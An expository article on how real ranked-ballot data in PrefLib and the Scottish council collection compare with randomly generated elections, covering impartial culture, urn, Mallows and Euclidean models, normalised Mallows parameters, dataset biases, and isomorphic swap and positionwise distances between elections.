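# Real ranked-ballot data from PrefLib compared with synthetic elections

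## Ranked elections and the models that generate them

In a ranked election, each voter puts the candidates in order of preference instead of marking a single favourite. Irish parliamentary elections work this way, as do the American Psychological Association's presidential elections. Researchers can also treat other data as ranked elections. In a Formula 1 season, for example, each race ranks the drivers by finishing place, so the races act as voters and the drivers as candidates. PrefLib, a public online library, holds both kinds of data.

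Researchers who study voting rules often use elections that a computer has generated at random instead of real ones. In *Map of Elections*, Szufa (2024) asks whether real elections resemble one another and how they relate to generated ones. Neither answer is obvious, because an Irish constituency and a motor-racing season share no candidates or voters, and there are many ways to generate an election at random.

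### Elections, ballots and swap distance

An election (many papers say "profile") is a set of candidates together with a collection of ballots that rank them. By convention *m* stands for the number of candidates and *n* for the number of voters. Take four candidates, A, B, C and D, and four voters:

- Voter 1: A, B, C, D
- Voter 2: B, A, D, C
- Voter 3: D, C, B, A
- Voter 4: C, A, and nothing further

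The first three voters cast complete ballots, which rank every candidate without ties. Voter 4 cast a top-truncated ballot, which ranks some favourites and leaves the rest unranked. Truncation is common in practice. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* that most voters in PrefLib's data from the 2002 Irish general election ranked only some top candidates. Each constituency in the data had 9 to 14 candidates and roughly 30,000 to 64,000 voters. The paper treats the missing part of a ballot as a tie. Under this reading, voter 4 prefers C to A, prefers both to B and D, and is indifferent between B and D. This is an assumption, since the voter may well have a view on B and D but not have written it down.

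Researchers mostly measure how far apart two ballots are using swap distance, called Kendall tau distance in statistics. It is the number of candidate pairs that the two rankings order differently. Four candidates make six pairs. Voters 1 and 2 disagree about A and B and about C and D, so their distance is 2. Voters 1 and 3 disagree about all six pairs, so their distance is 6, the largest possible. For *m* candidates, the maximum is *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The name "swap distance" comes from an equivalent definition, the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other.

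For truncated ballots, Faliszewski and colleagues add half a point for each pair that one voter ties and the other does not. Voters 1 and 4 disagree outright about A and C and about B and C, and voter 4 ties B and D but voter 1 does not, which gives 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would also add half a point on average. But when both voters leave the same pair unranked, the pair adds nothing, whereas two coin tosses would differ half the time.

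Swap distance gives no special weight to the top of a ballot. Swapping the first and second candidates counts as one point, the same as swapping the last two, although only the former matters under a voting rule that counts just first choices. Swap distance also assumes that both ballots rank the same candidates, so comparing whole elections with unrelated candidates requires additional steps.

### Why so many experiments use generated elections

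Researchers use experiments to answer some questions about voting rules that theory cannot usefully answer. They can prove which rules always elect a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate in a one-to-one majority contest, when there is one, and which rules sometimes fail to. But as Szufa observes, a rule that sometimes fails may do so only on a handful of bizarre elections, and it takes an experiment to find out. Researchers also use experiments to measure how long an algorithm takes to find the winners, or how often a voter could gain by misreporting a preference.

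Experiments often need elections of a particular size. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of timing a committee-election rule whose winners are hard to compute on elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. Many sources of real elections offer only three or four candidates. Trying every possible election is also infeasible, because ten candidates alone allow 3,628,800 different complete ballots. Experimenters therefore use a statistical culture, a probability model that generates random elections of whatever size they need, although their results may hold only for that model.

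How often researchers pay that price is known in some detail. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, went through three large artificial-intelligence conferences, AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS, from 2009 or 2010 to 2023. They filtered the papers by keyword and then checked by hand what was left. Of 846 papers at IJCAI 2023, 41 passed the filter and 7 stayed in. The whole search produced 163 papers with numerical experiments on elections of at least three candidates, and 130 of these dealt with ranked elections. Among the 130:

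- 62.3% used generated elections only;
- 13.8% used real elections only, which leaves about a quarter that used both;
- 16.2% used nothing except impartial culture, the crudest of the models below.

Szufa and colleagues report from the same survey that about half of the papers on ranked elections relied on a single data source. The survey counts each statistical culture as a separate source but all real data as one, so a paper that used five PrefLib datasets would still count as a single-source paper. This rule doesn't explain most of the single-source papers, because few used real data at all.

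An update adds the 2024 conferences. Boehmer and colleagues now count 179 papers, 140 of them on ranked elections. The share of these that use only generated data has fallen to 59.3%, while 14.3% use only real data. Impartial culture is the only source in 15.7%. The generated-only group grew from 81 papers to 83 while the total grew by ten, so unless older papers were reclassified, only two of the ten new papers used no real data. Ten papers are a small sample, but the change fits the slow drift towards several sources per paper that Boehmer and colleagues see over a longer period.

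### Impartial culture

The impartial culture model generates each voter's ranking independently, with all *m*! possible rankings of the *m* candidates equally likely. With four candidates, each ranking has probability 1/24. The model has no parameters to set.

The model assumes that no candidate is better known, more able or more popular than any other, and that voters have nothing in common that could make their ballots alike. With many thousands of voters, every one-to-one contest therefore ends close to a draw. Boehmer and colleagues trace the model to Guilbaud, who used it in 1952 to study how often majority preferences form a cycle, and they write that researchers commonly agree it does not generate realistic elections. Yet 55% of the papers on ranked elections in their updated survey use it. They partly defend this practice because the model has no parameters, so every experiment that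 includes it draws on the same distribution, which makes it a convenient baseline for comparing papers.

### The urn model

The urn model does not assume that voters are independent. The urn starts with one slip for each of the *m*! rankings. To produce each ballot, the experimenter draws a slip at random, records its ranking, and returns it with α · *m*! additional copies before the next draw. The contagion parameter α can be zero or any positive number.

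Suppose *k* ballots already exist, and *k*ᵣ of them carry the ranking *r*. The urn now holds *m*! (1 + α*k*) slips, so the next ballot carries *r* with probability

(1/*m*! + α*k*ᵣ) / (1 + α*k*).

A simpler description of the same process lets a computer simulate it without storing a huge number of slips. After *k* ballots, the next voter casts a fresh random ballot with probability 1/(1 + α*k*) and otherwise copies one of the *k* earlier ballots, each with equal chance. The *Urn Models* page in the documentation of PrefSampling, a Python library for generating elections, describes the model in a similar way. With α = 0.1, the second voter copies the first with probability 1/11, the eleventh voter is equally likely to copy or cast a fresh ballot, and the voter after the hundredth ballot copies with probability 10/11.

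At α = 0 the urn model is impartial culture, and as α grows without limit all ballots become identical. In between, the model produces blocs of voters with identical ballots, and the rankings of different blocs are unrelated. Berg (1985), in *Paradox of voting under an urn model*, proposed a model of this kind with a parameter for homogeneity among voters. This homogeneity comes only from copying whole ballots. When a voter copies A, B, C, D, the ballot A, B, D, C becomes no more likely than before, although the two differ only by a swap of the last two candidates.

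In the updated survey, 15.7% of the ranked-election papers use the model, typically with α set to 10/*m*!, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The value 10/*m*! shrinks rapidly as the number of candidates grows. With four candidates it is about 0.42, which gives strong contagion. With ten it is less than 0.000003, and an election with 100 voters would almost certainly contain no copied ballots. Szufa and colleagues instead draw α from a Gamma distribution (shape 0.8, scale 1), after checking experimentally that about half of the resulting elections are closer to unanimity and half are closer to an even spread over all rankings.

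### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. If *d* is the swap distance between a ranking and the central one, its probability is

φ^*d* / *Z*, with *Z* = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(*m*−1)).

The divisor *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to one. The spread parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and each further disagreement with the central ranking multiplies a ballot's probability by φ. At φ = 0 every ballot matches the central ranking, and at φ = 1 distance has no effect and the model becomes impartial culture.

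If the central ranking is A, B, C, D and φ = 0.5, then *Z* is about 4.92. Voter 1's ballot matches the central ranking and has probability 20.3%. Voter 2's ballot, at distance 2, has probability 5.1%, and voter 3's, a complete reversal, has probability 0.3%. Under impartial culture, each ballot would have probability 4.2%.

In practice, a program builds the ballot by inserting candidates one at a time in the order of the central ranking. A comes first. B goes below A with probability 2/3 and above A with probability 1/3. C goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and first with probability 1/7. D goes last with probability 8/15, and each higher place is half as likely as the one below it. Each step up adds one disagreement with the central ranking and multiplies the probability by φ, so the finished ballots have exactly the probabilities given by the formula.

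In the Mallows model, there is one correct or generally accepted ranking, and each voter reports it with independent errors. This suits a sports competition better than a contested political question. In *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) interpret a small φ as a field of athletes who differ greatly in strength, where a weaker one rarely beats a stronger one, and a φ near 1 as a field in which even the weakest may win some contests. When opinion divides into camps, researchers sometimes mix several Mallows models with different central rankings. Some form of the model appears in 30% of the ranked-election papers in the updated survey.

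### Euclidean models

A Euclidean model places every candidate and voter at a random point in a space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The experimenter chooses the number of dimensions and the distribution of the points, most often a uniform distribution over a line segment, a square or a cube. Some experiments use points on a circle or a sphere instead.

Suppose four candidates are on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.1, B at 0.4, C at 0.7 and D at 0.9, and each voter ranks them from nearest to farthest. A voter at 0.2 ranks them A, B, C, D, and a voter at 0.45 ranks them B, C, A, D. The ranking changes only where a voter's position crosses the midpoint between two candidates. There are six such midpoints, so an electorate of any size can cast only seven of the 24 possible ballots. For example, no voter can rank A first and D second. These restrictions loosen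 with more dimensions.

The Euclidean model assumes that voters judge candidates by the same few characteristics, such as a position between left and right, and differ only in their own positions. Voters do not influence one another, but their ballots are related because the candidates' positions are the same for everyone. Euclidean models appear in 33 papers (23.6%) in the updated survey. Two dimensions are the most common choice (25 papers), followed by one (20), and a few experiments use up to twenty.

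### The same φ with 5 and with 50 candidates

An experimenter who wants to know how a method copes with larger elections will naturally fix φ and raise the number of candidates. The elections then change in character as well as in size. To see this, one needs the average number of disagreements between a Mallows ballot and the central ranking, for which Boehmer and colleagues quote a formula by Diaconis and Ram. For φ below 1 the expected swap distance is

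*m*φ/(1 − φ) − Σ *i*φ^*i*/(1 − φ^*i*), with the sum running over *i* = 1, …, *m*.

For five candidates and φ = 0.5, the first term is 5 and the sum is 1 + 2/3 + 3/7 + 4/15 + 5/31, or about 2.52, so a ballot reverses an average of 2.48 of the ten pairs. For fifty candidates, the first term is 50 and the sum is about 2.74, so a ballot reverses an average of about 47 of the 1,225 pairs. Increasing the number of candidates while keeping φ fixed therefore turns a loose consensus into near-unanimity, with the share of reversed pairs falling from about a quarter to under 4%.

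In the insertion procedure at φ = 0.5, a newly inserted candidate moves up less than one place on average, no matter how many candidates are already on the ballot. Disagreements therefore grow in proportion to the number of candidates, but the number of pairs grows with its square, so the share of pairs in disagreement falls as candidates are added.

The remedy is to fix the share of disagreement and let φ adjust. A completely random ballot reverses half of all pairs on average, that is *m*(*m* − 1)/4 of them. The rescaled parameter norm-φ is the expected swap distance from the central ranking divided by this number:

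norm-φ = 4 · (expected swap distance) / (*m*(*m* − 1)).

It is 0 for unanimity and 1 for impartial culture, whatever the number of candidates. For φ = 0.5 it comes out as follows.

| Candidates | Pairs | Expected reversals at φ = 0.5 | norm-φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.48 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 45 | 7.27 | 0.323 |
| 20 | 190 | 17.26 | 0.182 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 47.26 | 0.077 |

No simple formula converts norm-φ to φ, so a program searches for the φ that gives the desired value. A norm-φ of 0.5 requires φ ≈ 0.504 with five candidates and φ ≈ 0.899 with fifty. This dependence on the number of candidates also undermines the common practice of picking φ uniformly between 0 and 1 to cover all degrees of agreement. With fifty candidates, about nine in ten such picks would fall in the more unanimous half of the norm-φ scale.

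*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) introduced the rescaling, at first under the name rel-φ and on a scale from 0 to 0.5. In its experiments, elections with 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates generated at one fixed value, 0.375, always ended up in very similar places relative to a set of extreme elections, so the rescaling works as intended. Boehmer and colleagues examined whether real elections behave the same way, using three collections in which the number of candidates varies widely: weekly rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and the stages of the Tour de France. In all three, a measure of how far the rankings are from unanimity stayed level as the number of candidates rose. To fit these data, plain φ would have to change with the number of candidates. Spotify charts with 50 to 60 songs suggest a φ of about 0.6, and those with 160 songs a φ of about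 0.8, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a change in listening habits. All three collections plausibly have something like a true order behind them, so the finding bears more directly on sports results and charts than on political ballots.

This confusion can affect an experiment's conclusions. Boehmer and colleagues cite a comparison of two algorithms at φ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, first with 10 alternatives and then with 20. The new algorithm's advantage looked more pronounced with 20. That could be because it scales better, or because it does well when ballots agree and the larger test contained more agreement.

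When norm-φ is fixed at 0.5, the top candidate of the central ranking comes first on 51% of ballots with five candidates but only 10% with fifty. When φ is fixed at 0.5, the share is about half in both cases. Boehmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the added candidates. Under plain φ, each new candidate is worse than all the existing ones and hardly threatens the favourite, while under norm-φ new candidates are of random quality and some are nearly as good as the favourite. They generally recommend norm-φ but suggest that plain φ may suit some cases better, such as published lists of the best smartphones, where a longer list mostly adds weaker phones at the end.

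## What PrefLib and later ballot collections contain

Researchers need real ballots to find out which values of φ or α are realistic. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) calls PrefLib the biggest and most prominent source. Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh, computer scientists then working in Sydney, founded the library in 2013.

### Why Mattei and Walsh founded it

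Mattei and Walsh work in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and other collective decisions. Much of the field's research at the time proved that certain tasks, such as working out how to manipulate an election, are too hard for any fast algorithm. Such a proof only requires that some elections be difficult, and those may be huge or contrived. In *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective*, Mattei and Walsh recall that they wanted to know how often such elections occur in practice. They also wanted to check common assumptions about voters, such as that everyone ranks every candidate or sees politics as a line from left to right. They suspected that researchers had chosen these assumptions by intuition or for mathematical convenience.

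Mattei and Walsh uploaded the first 40 files on 15 March 2013. The files came from five sources, took up about 10 megabytes and had all featured in the founders' publications. They modelled PrefLib on the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a shared collection of test data for machine learning, and Walsh had already helped to build a similar library of constraint problems. They also hoped to run competitions like the Netflix Prize, in which outsiders used film ratings released by Netflix to try to improve its recommendations. They dropped this plan partly because of privacy concerns, after lawsuits over the sequel to that contest.

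Mattei and Walsh introduced the library in the 2013 paper *PREFLIB* and used its data for an early test of impartial culture. They computed the share of ballots with each possible ranking and measured the Euclidean distance between these shares and the equal shares that impartial culture predicts. For comparison, they invented a distribution in which every probability was off by 50%. The real data were much further from impartial culture than this distribution was.

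However, this test is very hard to pass when there are few voters. With *K* possible rankings and *n* voters, ballots drawn from impartial culture have an expected squared distance of (1 − 1/*K*)/*n* from the equal shares, compared with 1/(4*K*) for the invented distribution. A true impartial-culture election therefore tends to be further from equal shares than the 50% benchmark unless it has about four voters for every possible ranking, or roughly 480 voters with five candidates, 2,900 with six and 14.5 million with ten. Mattei and Walsh warned that they had too few ballots to draw many conclusions. Their result is informative only for elections with few candidates and many voters.

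### How the files record ballots

PrefLib's *Format Specification* defines four file types for ranked ballots. The type depends on whether every ballot ranks all the candidates and whether any ballot contains ties.

| | No ties | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every ballot includes all candidates | SOC (strict orders, complete) | TOC (tied orders, complete) |
| Some ballots may leave candidates out | SOI (strict orders, incomplete) | TOI (tied orders, incomplete) |

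Each file must use the most restrictive type that fits, so a single incomplete ballot changes a file from SOC to SOI. CAT files record how voters sort candidates into categories such as "yes" and "no". This includes approval ballots, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. WMD files describe matching problems, such as which kidney donors could give to which patients.

PrefLib also labels each file by what its editors did to the data. "Original" means they only converted the format. "Induced" means they put the same information in another form, for example by turning rankings into pairwise comparisons. "Imbued" means they added an assumption, and "synthetic" means a computer generated the data.

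In the 2002 leadership election of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, 475 voters chose among three people and a fourth option, "None Of The Above". Nine of them ranked only Bdale Garbee. PrefLib keeps their ballots as cast in an SOI file and, in a second, "imbued" file, adds the other three options in a tie below Garbee. In the imbued file, these voters therefore appear indifferent between the other two people and "None Of The Above". Mattei and Walsh recommend imbued and induced files for testing algorithms but urge caution about drawing broad conclusions from them.

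Even plain conversion loses some information. Several US cities let voters leave a rank blank and rank candidates below it. PrefLib ignored the blanks and kept only the order, so a candidate deliberately ranked third, below an empty second place, appears as the second choice.

### Ballots that people cast

The table gives the size of the main datasets of ballots and survey answers, according to PrefLib.

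| Dataset | Elections | Candidates | Voters in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish general election, 2002 | 3 | 9–14 | 29,988–64,081 |
| Glasgow City Council, 2007 | 21 | 8–13 | 5,199–12,744 |
| Aspen mayor and council, 2009 | 2 | 5 and 11 | about 2,500 |
| Minneapolis city offices, 2009 | 2 | 7–400 | about 30,000 |
| Debian project | 8 | 4–9 | about 400 |
| Electoral Reform Society (ERS) | 86 | 3–29 | 9–3,419 |
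| American Psychological Association (APA), 1998–2009 | 12 | 5 | 13,318–20,239 |
| Sushi survey, short list | 1 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Sushi survey, long list | 1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| T-shirt designs | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| Cities survey | 2 | 36 and 48 | 392 |

The Irish data cover three constituencies, Dublin North, Dublin West and Meath. The votes are no longer on the site where they were first posted. In Dublin North, 43,942 voters cast 19,299 different ballots for 12 candidates. Ireland and Glasgow use the single transferable vote (STV), which fills several seats from ranked ballots. It transfers votes to voters' next choices when a candidate is eliminated or has more votes than a seat requires.

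The Minneapolis contests, for a parks commissioner and a tax assessor, reach 400 candidates only because voters could write in names, including Mickey Mouse and Yoda. PrefLib also offers a version without the write-ins, which is a very different election to study. Other American files come from San Francisco, Oakland, Burlington and several smaller places. The library's largest political dataset of ranked ballots covers the Australian state of New South Wales. It has 279 files, one for each of the 93 districts in the state elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. Voters there had to mark only one candidate and could rank as many more as they liked.

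The ERS ballots come from trade unions, professional bodies and other non-profit organisations. The Electoral Reform Society, a British group that campaigns for STV, gathered the results to support its case. Nicolaus Tideman later obtained public research money to have the ballots tabulated and gave them to PrefLib. Some files contain every ballot from an election, and others contain only a random sample. In the APA's presidential elections, members could rank any number of the five candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues mention some tension between academic and clinical psychologists in these elections.

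The surveys differ in who answered, what they were asked and how many options they ranked. Toshihiro Kamishima asked 5,000 people about sushi. On the short list they ranked all ten kinds, while on the long list they ranked only their ten favourites out of 100. The T-shirt voters were 30 members of a research group at NICTA, the Australian institute where Mattei and Walsh worked when they founded PrefLib. The cities survey, held at a technology exhibition in Patras, Greece, in April 2016, asked visitors to estimate facts rather than state preferences. Each of the 392 visitors received six random cities out of 36 and ranked them by cost of living, then ranked six countries out of 48 by population. Each city appears on only 57 to 70 ballots, and anyone who needs complete rankings of all 36 has to invent most of each one.

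### Rankings that researchers derived

Other PrefLib datasets contain rankings that researchers inferred from data such as Netflix users' star ratings of films. A researcher can treat a user who gave three films five, three and one stars as a voter who ranks the films in that order. Mattei (2011), in *Empirical evaluation of voting rules with strictly ordered preference data*, derived several million elections this way, more than all earlier studies combined. PrefLib hosts 200 of them, half with three candidates and half with four. A five-star scale can rank at most five films without ties, so elections derived this way cannot have more than five candidates.

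Mattei reasonably argues that Netflix users have a reason to rate films honestly because they want good recommendations, whereas people who answer a random survey have little to gain. But a Netflix election includes only users who rated every film in it, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. The voters are therefore an unusual part of each film's audience, and anyone who avoided one of the films, perhaps out of strong dislike for its genre, has no vote.

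Figure skating is closer to an ordinary election, because judges do evaluate the skaters. PrefLib has 48 such files from the 1998 season, most with 10 to 25 skaters and 8 to 10 judges. In the paper that introduced PrefLib, Mattei and Walsh print one file in full, from a women's qualifying group at the world championships with 20 skaters and nine judges. All nine judges put Maria Butyrskaya first and eight put Anna Rechnio second, but no two submitted the same complete ranking.

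One Formula 1 dataset treats each season from 1950 to 2020 as an election, with races as voters. Another treats each race as an election in which every lap ranks the drivers by lap time. According to Boehmer and Schaar, an average season has about 15 races and 44 drivers before any processing. Far fewer drivers start a single race, so many are missing from most of the season's ballots.

The web-search elections have only four voters, the search engines Bing, Google, Yahoo and Ask. Robert Bredereck collected their results for various queries, and the largest files have around 2,000 websites as candidates. The engines often list different sites, so PrefLib also offers a "clean" version with only the sites the engines have in common, which leaves at most 242 candidates.

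Some of the datasets that PrefLib lists under "politics" are also derived. Those for British general elections and Polish local elections treat each constituency as one voter, with the alternatives ranked by their vote totals there. Possibly no individual voter held that ranking. Another dataset converts survey scores, which people gave their country's parties from 0 to 10, into rankings.

### How much of the library suits an experiment

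A typical experiment on voting rules assumes complete ballots and often at least ten candidates. Few PrefLib elections meet both conditions. Boehmer and Schaar count 701 elections in 36 datasets, based on a survey from around 2022. Only 165 of these elections, from eight sources, had ten or more candidates and not too many ties.

They trace the shortage to how people rank. Ranking four candidates is easy, but few people will rank fifteen, so an election with many candidates mostly produces short ballots. The founders had met the same problem. In 2013 the library had 220 files of complete strict orders and 118 of incomplete ones, and the incomplete files included the actual elections from Dublin, Glasgow and the trade unions. On average, 80% of the ballots in those elections were incomplete, and many named just one candidate. Mattei and Walsh concluded that theorists should extend their results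 to incomplete ballots. They considered it hazardous to drop such ballots or fill them in at random, since both add assumptions about what the voters think.

Most experimenters have filled in or cut down the data anyway. Boehmer and Schaar instead derived 7,582 elections from sports results, music charts and statistical indicators. These elections contain almost no ties, but they concede that many readers will see the absence of human voters as a drawback.

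PrefLib has since taken in much of this material, and its composition has changed as a result. In 2026 its home page lists 75 datasets and 15,500 files, more than 2.85 gigabytes in total. Adding up the counts given for each dataset shows where the files come from:

- 7,571 files (49%) belong to 16 datasets from Boehmer and Schaar's project, and 5,024 of these are power rankings of American college sports teams.
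- 2,710 files (17%) record small discussion groups in a Google DeepMind experiment, where five people ranked four statements written by a language model.
- 2,016 files (13%) hold approval ballots from two blockchain networks.
- 343 files (2%) carry PrefLib's STV tag, which covers the ranked political ballots from Ireland, Glasgow, the US cities and New South Wales.

A file drawn at random from today's library would therefore be a college sports ranking about one time in three and a ranked ballot file from a public election about one time in 45. An average over all of PrefLib mostly describes what its largest donors happened to collect. Treating each dataset as one unit avoids this, but it gives the T-shirt dataset, which has 30 voters, the same weight as the dataset covering all of New South Wales.

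### Who is missing

Mattei and Walsh write that PrefLib grew as they asked to host interesting datasets and other researchers offered theirs. As a result, a few donors shaped much of the collection, which was not designed as a sample of the world's elections. Jeffrey O'Neill, who ran a website about STV software, contributed to eleven of the twelve datasets tagged STV, all except New South Wales.

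Those twelve datasets come from Ireland, Scotland, the United States and Australia. A place can appear among them only if it uses ranked ballots and somebody releases the individual votes, not just the totals. Most countries do not use ranked ballots. The data cannot show what ranked ballots would look like in a country that has never used them, because its voters might rank candidates quite differently and because a voting system also affects which candidates run and how parties campaign.

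French researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by asking volunteers to test other voting methods during presidential elections. In 2002, more than 75% of voters at the chosen polling stations also cast an experimental approval ballot. The 2012 online experiment recruited participants through social media and email lists, so they may differ a lot from the electorate.

In the non-political datasets, many of the voters are students, academics or software developers. A widely used set of breakfast preferences, published in 1972, comes from 21 business students at Wharton and their wives. Another dataset records how participants in a summer school on voting theory chose their favourite posters. These are real preferences, but from people whom researchers could easily reach.

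Requiring consent can also distort a dataset. Reviewers for AAMAS, an artificial-intelligence conference, bid by stating which submitted papers they would like to review, and PrefLib's 2015 file includes only reviewers who agreed to take part. It covers 201 of the 281 reviewers (72%) but only 9,817 of the 22,360 bids (44%). Missing papers explain part of the difference, but the file includes more than nine-tenths of the papers, so the reviewers who stayed out must have bid on far more papers, on average, than those who joined.

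PrefLib leaves out some elections that were considered uninteresting, such as those from years when Debian had only a few candidates. Its New South Wales files also omit invalid ballots. Both decisions are reasonable, but researchers can't use these files to study how often elections are uncontested or how often voters make mistakes.

The data can still be used to test a statistical culture. A model that cannot produce anything like the Glasgow ballots fails for Glasgow, however unusual Glasgow may be. General claims about real elections are much weaker, because a finding that they cluster in some region, or never show a certain pattern, covers only the kinds of election that reached the library.

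### The Scottish council elections

The largest recent addition to public ranked-ballot data eases some of these problems. David McCune and Adam Graham-Squire compiled the ballots of 1,100 Scottish local council elections held between 2007 and 2022, and the collection is available on GitHub. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) describe its origin in *Proportional Representation in Practice*. Scotland has 32 council areas, each divided into wards, and since 2007 every ward has elected its councillors by STV. Of the 1,100 elections, 1,070 filled more than one seat. Voters cast 5,485,379 ballots in those 1,070, about 5,100 per election.

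PrefLib's Scottish data consist of the 21 Glasgow wards from 2007. The new collection has about fifty times as many elections, and more than three times as many as all of PrefLib's STV-tagged files combined. It also covers cities and rural areas under the same rules, so researchers can compare hundreds of contests without having to account for different voting systems. But most of its elections had only six to nine candidates, too few for an experiment that requires ten.

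## How the likeness of two elections is measured

To compare a Scottish ward election with one generated by the urn model, researchers need a distance between elections that does not depend on the names of the candidates or voters.

### Elections that differ only in their names

Szufa gives a toy example in which three children rank animals and three adults rank food.

| Children | Adults |
|---|---|
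| Veronica: pig, snail, rabbit | Newman: risotto, salad, pizza |
| John: snail, pig, rabbit | Veil: pizza, salad, risotto |
| Nicholas: rabbit, snail, pig | Johnson: salad, pizza, risotto |

Two elections are isomorphic if renaming the candidates and reordering the ballots can make them identical. For example, replacing pig with pizza, snail with salad and rabbit with risotto turns Veronica's ballot into Veil's, John's into Johnson's and Nicholas's into Newman's. A distance used to compare unrelated elections should be zero for any isomorphic pair.

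A distance that ignores candidates' names also ignores which candidates are popular. An election in which everyone ranks A, B, C is isomorphic to one in which everyone ranks C, B, A, even though the winner of one comes last in the other. Because such a distance compares patterns of agreement among voters, it would be a poor tool for tracking how one electorate's view of the same candidates changes over time.

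Testing for isomorphism is easy when all ballots are complete. The method in *How Similar Are Two Elections?* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2026) matches one ballot from the first election with each ballot in the second in turn. Each match fixes the new name of every candidate, because first place must correspond to first place, second to second, and so on. The method then checks whether the other ballots agree under that renaming. With 10 candidates and 50 voters, this means trying only 50 renamings instead of 3,628,800. The shortcut fails if voters may tie candidates, because a tied ballot no longer fixes all the names. The problem then becomes at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a famously difficult question in computer science.

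### The isomorphic swap distance

Few pairs of elections are exactly isomorphic, so the useful question is how far they are from being so. The isomorphic swap distance answers it for two elections with equal numbers of candidates and equal numbers of voters. Rename the candidates of one election as those of the other, pair each voter with a voter in the other election, and add up the swap distances between the paired ballots. The distance is the smallest total that any renaming and any pairing can give:

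*d*(*E*, *F*) = min over σ and ν of Σ swap(σ(*v*ᵢ), *u*_ν(*i*)),

where σ renames the candidates, ν pairs the voters, and *v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the ballots of *E* and *F*.

Take two elections with three voters each:

- First election: A, B, C; B, C, A; B, A, C
- Second election: X, Y, Z; X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z

Renaming A as Y, B as X and C as Z turns the first election's ballots into Y, X, Z; X, Z, Y; and X, Y, Z. Two of these exactly match ballots in the second election. The remaining ballot, X, Z, Y, is one swap away from the second election's remaining ballot, X, Y, Z, so the total is 1. No renaming can give 0, because the second election contains two identical ballots and the first contains none. *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2022), the source of these elections, illustrates the calculation by renaming A as X and B as Y, which gives a total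 of 2. Even in an example this small, the result depends on finding the best renaming.

Once the renaming is fixed, a standard algorithm quickly finds the best pairing of voters. Choosing the renaming is the hard part. If all ballots in one election are identical, the distance equals the Kemeny score of the other election, which is the smallest total disagreement that any single ranking can have with that election's ballots. Finding this score is NP-complete even with four voters, so a method that is fast in every case would also quickly solve a large class of notoriously hard problems. Computing the isomorphic swap distance is at least as hard, because it includes this case.

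The distance is also hard to approximate. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the error factor of any fast algorithm must grow almost in proportion to the number of candidates, unless the network problem also has a fast solution. Their own simple algorithm guarantees an answer no more than 2*m* times the true distance for *m* candidates, or 20 times for 10 candidates. In practice, researchers use optimised trial and error. Boehmer and colleagues compared all 57,630 pairs among 340 elections, and found that 10 candidates and 50 voters was the largest size they could handle within a few weeks.

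### The positionwise distance

Researchers therefore mostly use the positionwise distance, which replaces the ballots with a summary. The summary is the frequency matrix, a table of the share of ballots that place each candidate in each position. Here are the matrices of the two elections above, side by side:

| Position | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
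| Second | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Third | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each candidate's column adds up to 1, and so does each row within an election.

The next step is to compare every candidate of one election with every candidate of the other, using the earth mover's distance. This distance treats a column as heaps of earth, one per position. Moving a share *s* of the earth by *k* positions contributes *s* · *k*, and the distance is the smallest total that turns one column into the other. Moving 1/3 from third place to second turns A's column into Y's, so their distance is 1/3. A quicker way to calculate the distance is to add up the absolute differences between the two columns' running totals. A's running totals are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and Y's are 1/3, 1, 1, which again gives 1/3.

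Szufa and colleagues chose this distance because it treats first place as closer to second than to last. If they had added up the differences between the entries of two columns instead, a candidate whom everyone ranks first would be as far from one whom everyone ranks second as from one whom everyone ranks last.

The nine comparisons in the example cost:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
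| B | 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C | 4/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last step is to match the candidates one to one at the lowest total cost. Matching A with Y, B with X and C with Z costs 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. The other five matchings cost between 4/3 and 10/3, so the positionwise distance is 2/3. In general,

POS(*E*, *F*) = min over σ of Σ emd(column of *c* in *E*, column of σ(*c*) in *F*),

where σ runs over all one-to-one matchings and the sum runs over the candidates *c* of *E*.

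This matching step is fast because matching A with Y adds the same amount to the total distance however the other candidates are matched. A computer can therefore calculate these amounts once and solve a standard assignment problem. Swap distance is based on pairs of candidates, so the effect of matching A with Y depends on how B and C are matched, which makes the calculation much slower. Using the faster method, Szufa and colleagues needed at most a few hours on a desktop computer to make maps of several hundred elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters each.

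Positionwise distances grow with the number of candidates, *m*, so researchers usually divide them by the largest possible value, (*m*² − 1)/3. For three candidates the maximum is 8/3, and the two elections are a quarter of that distance apart.

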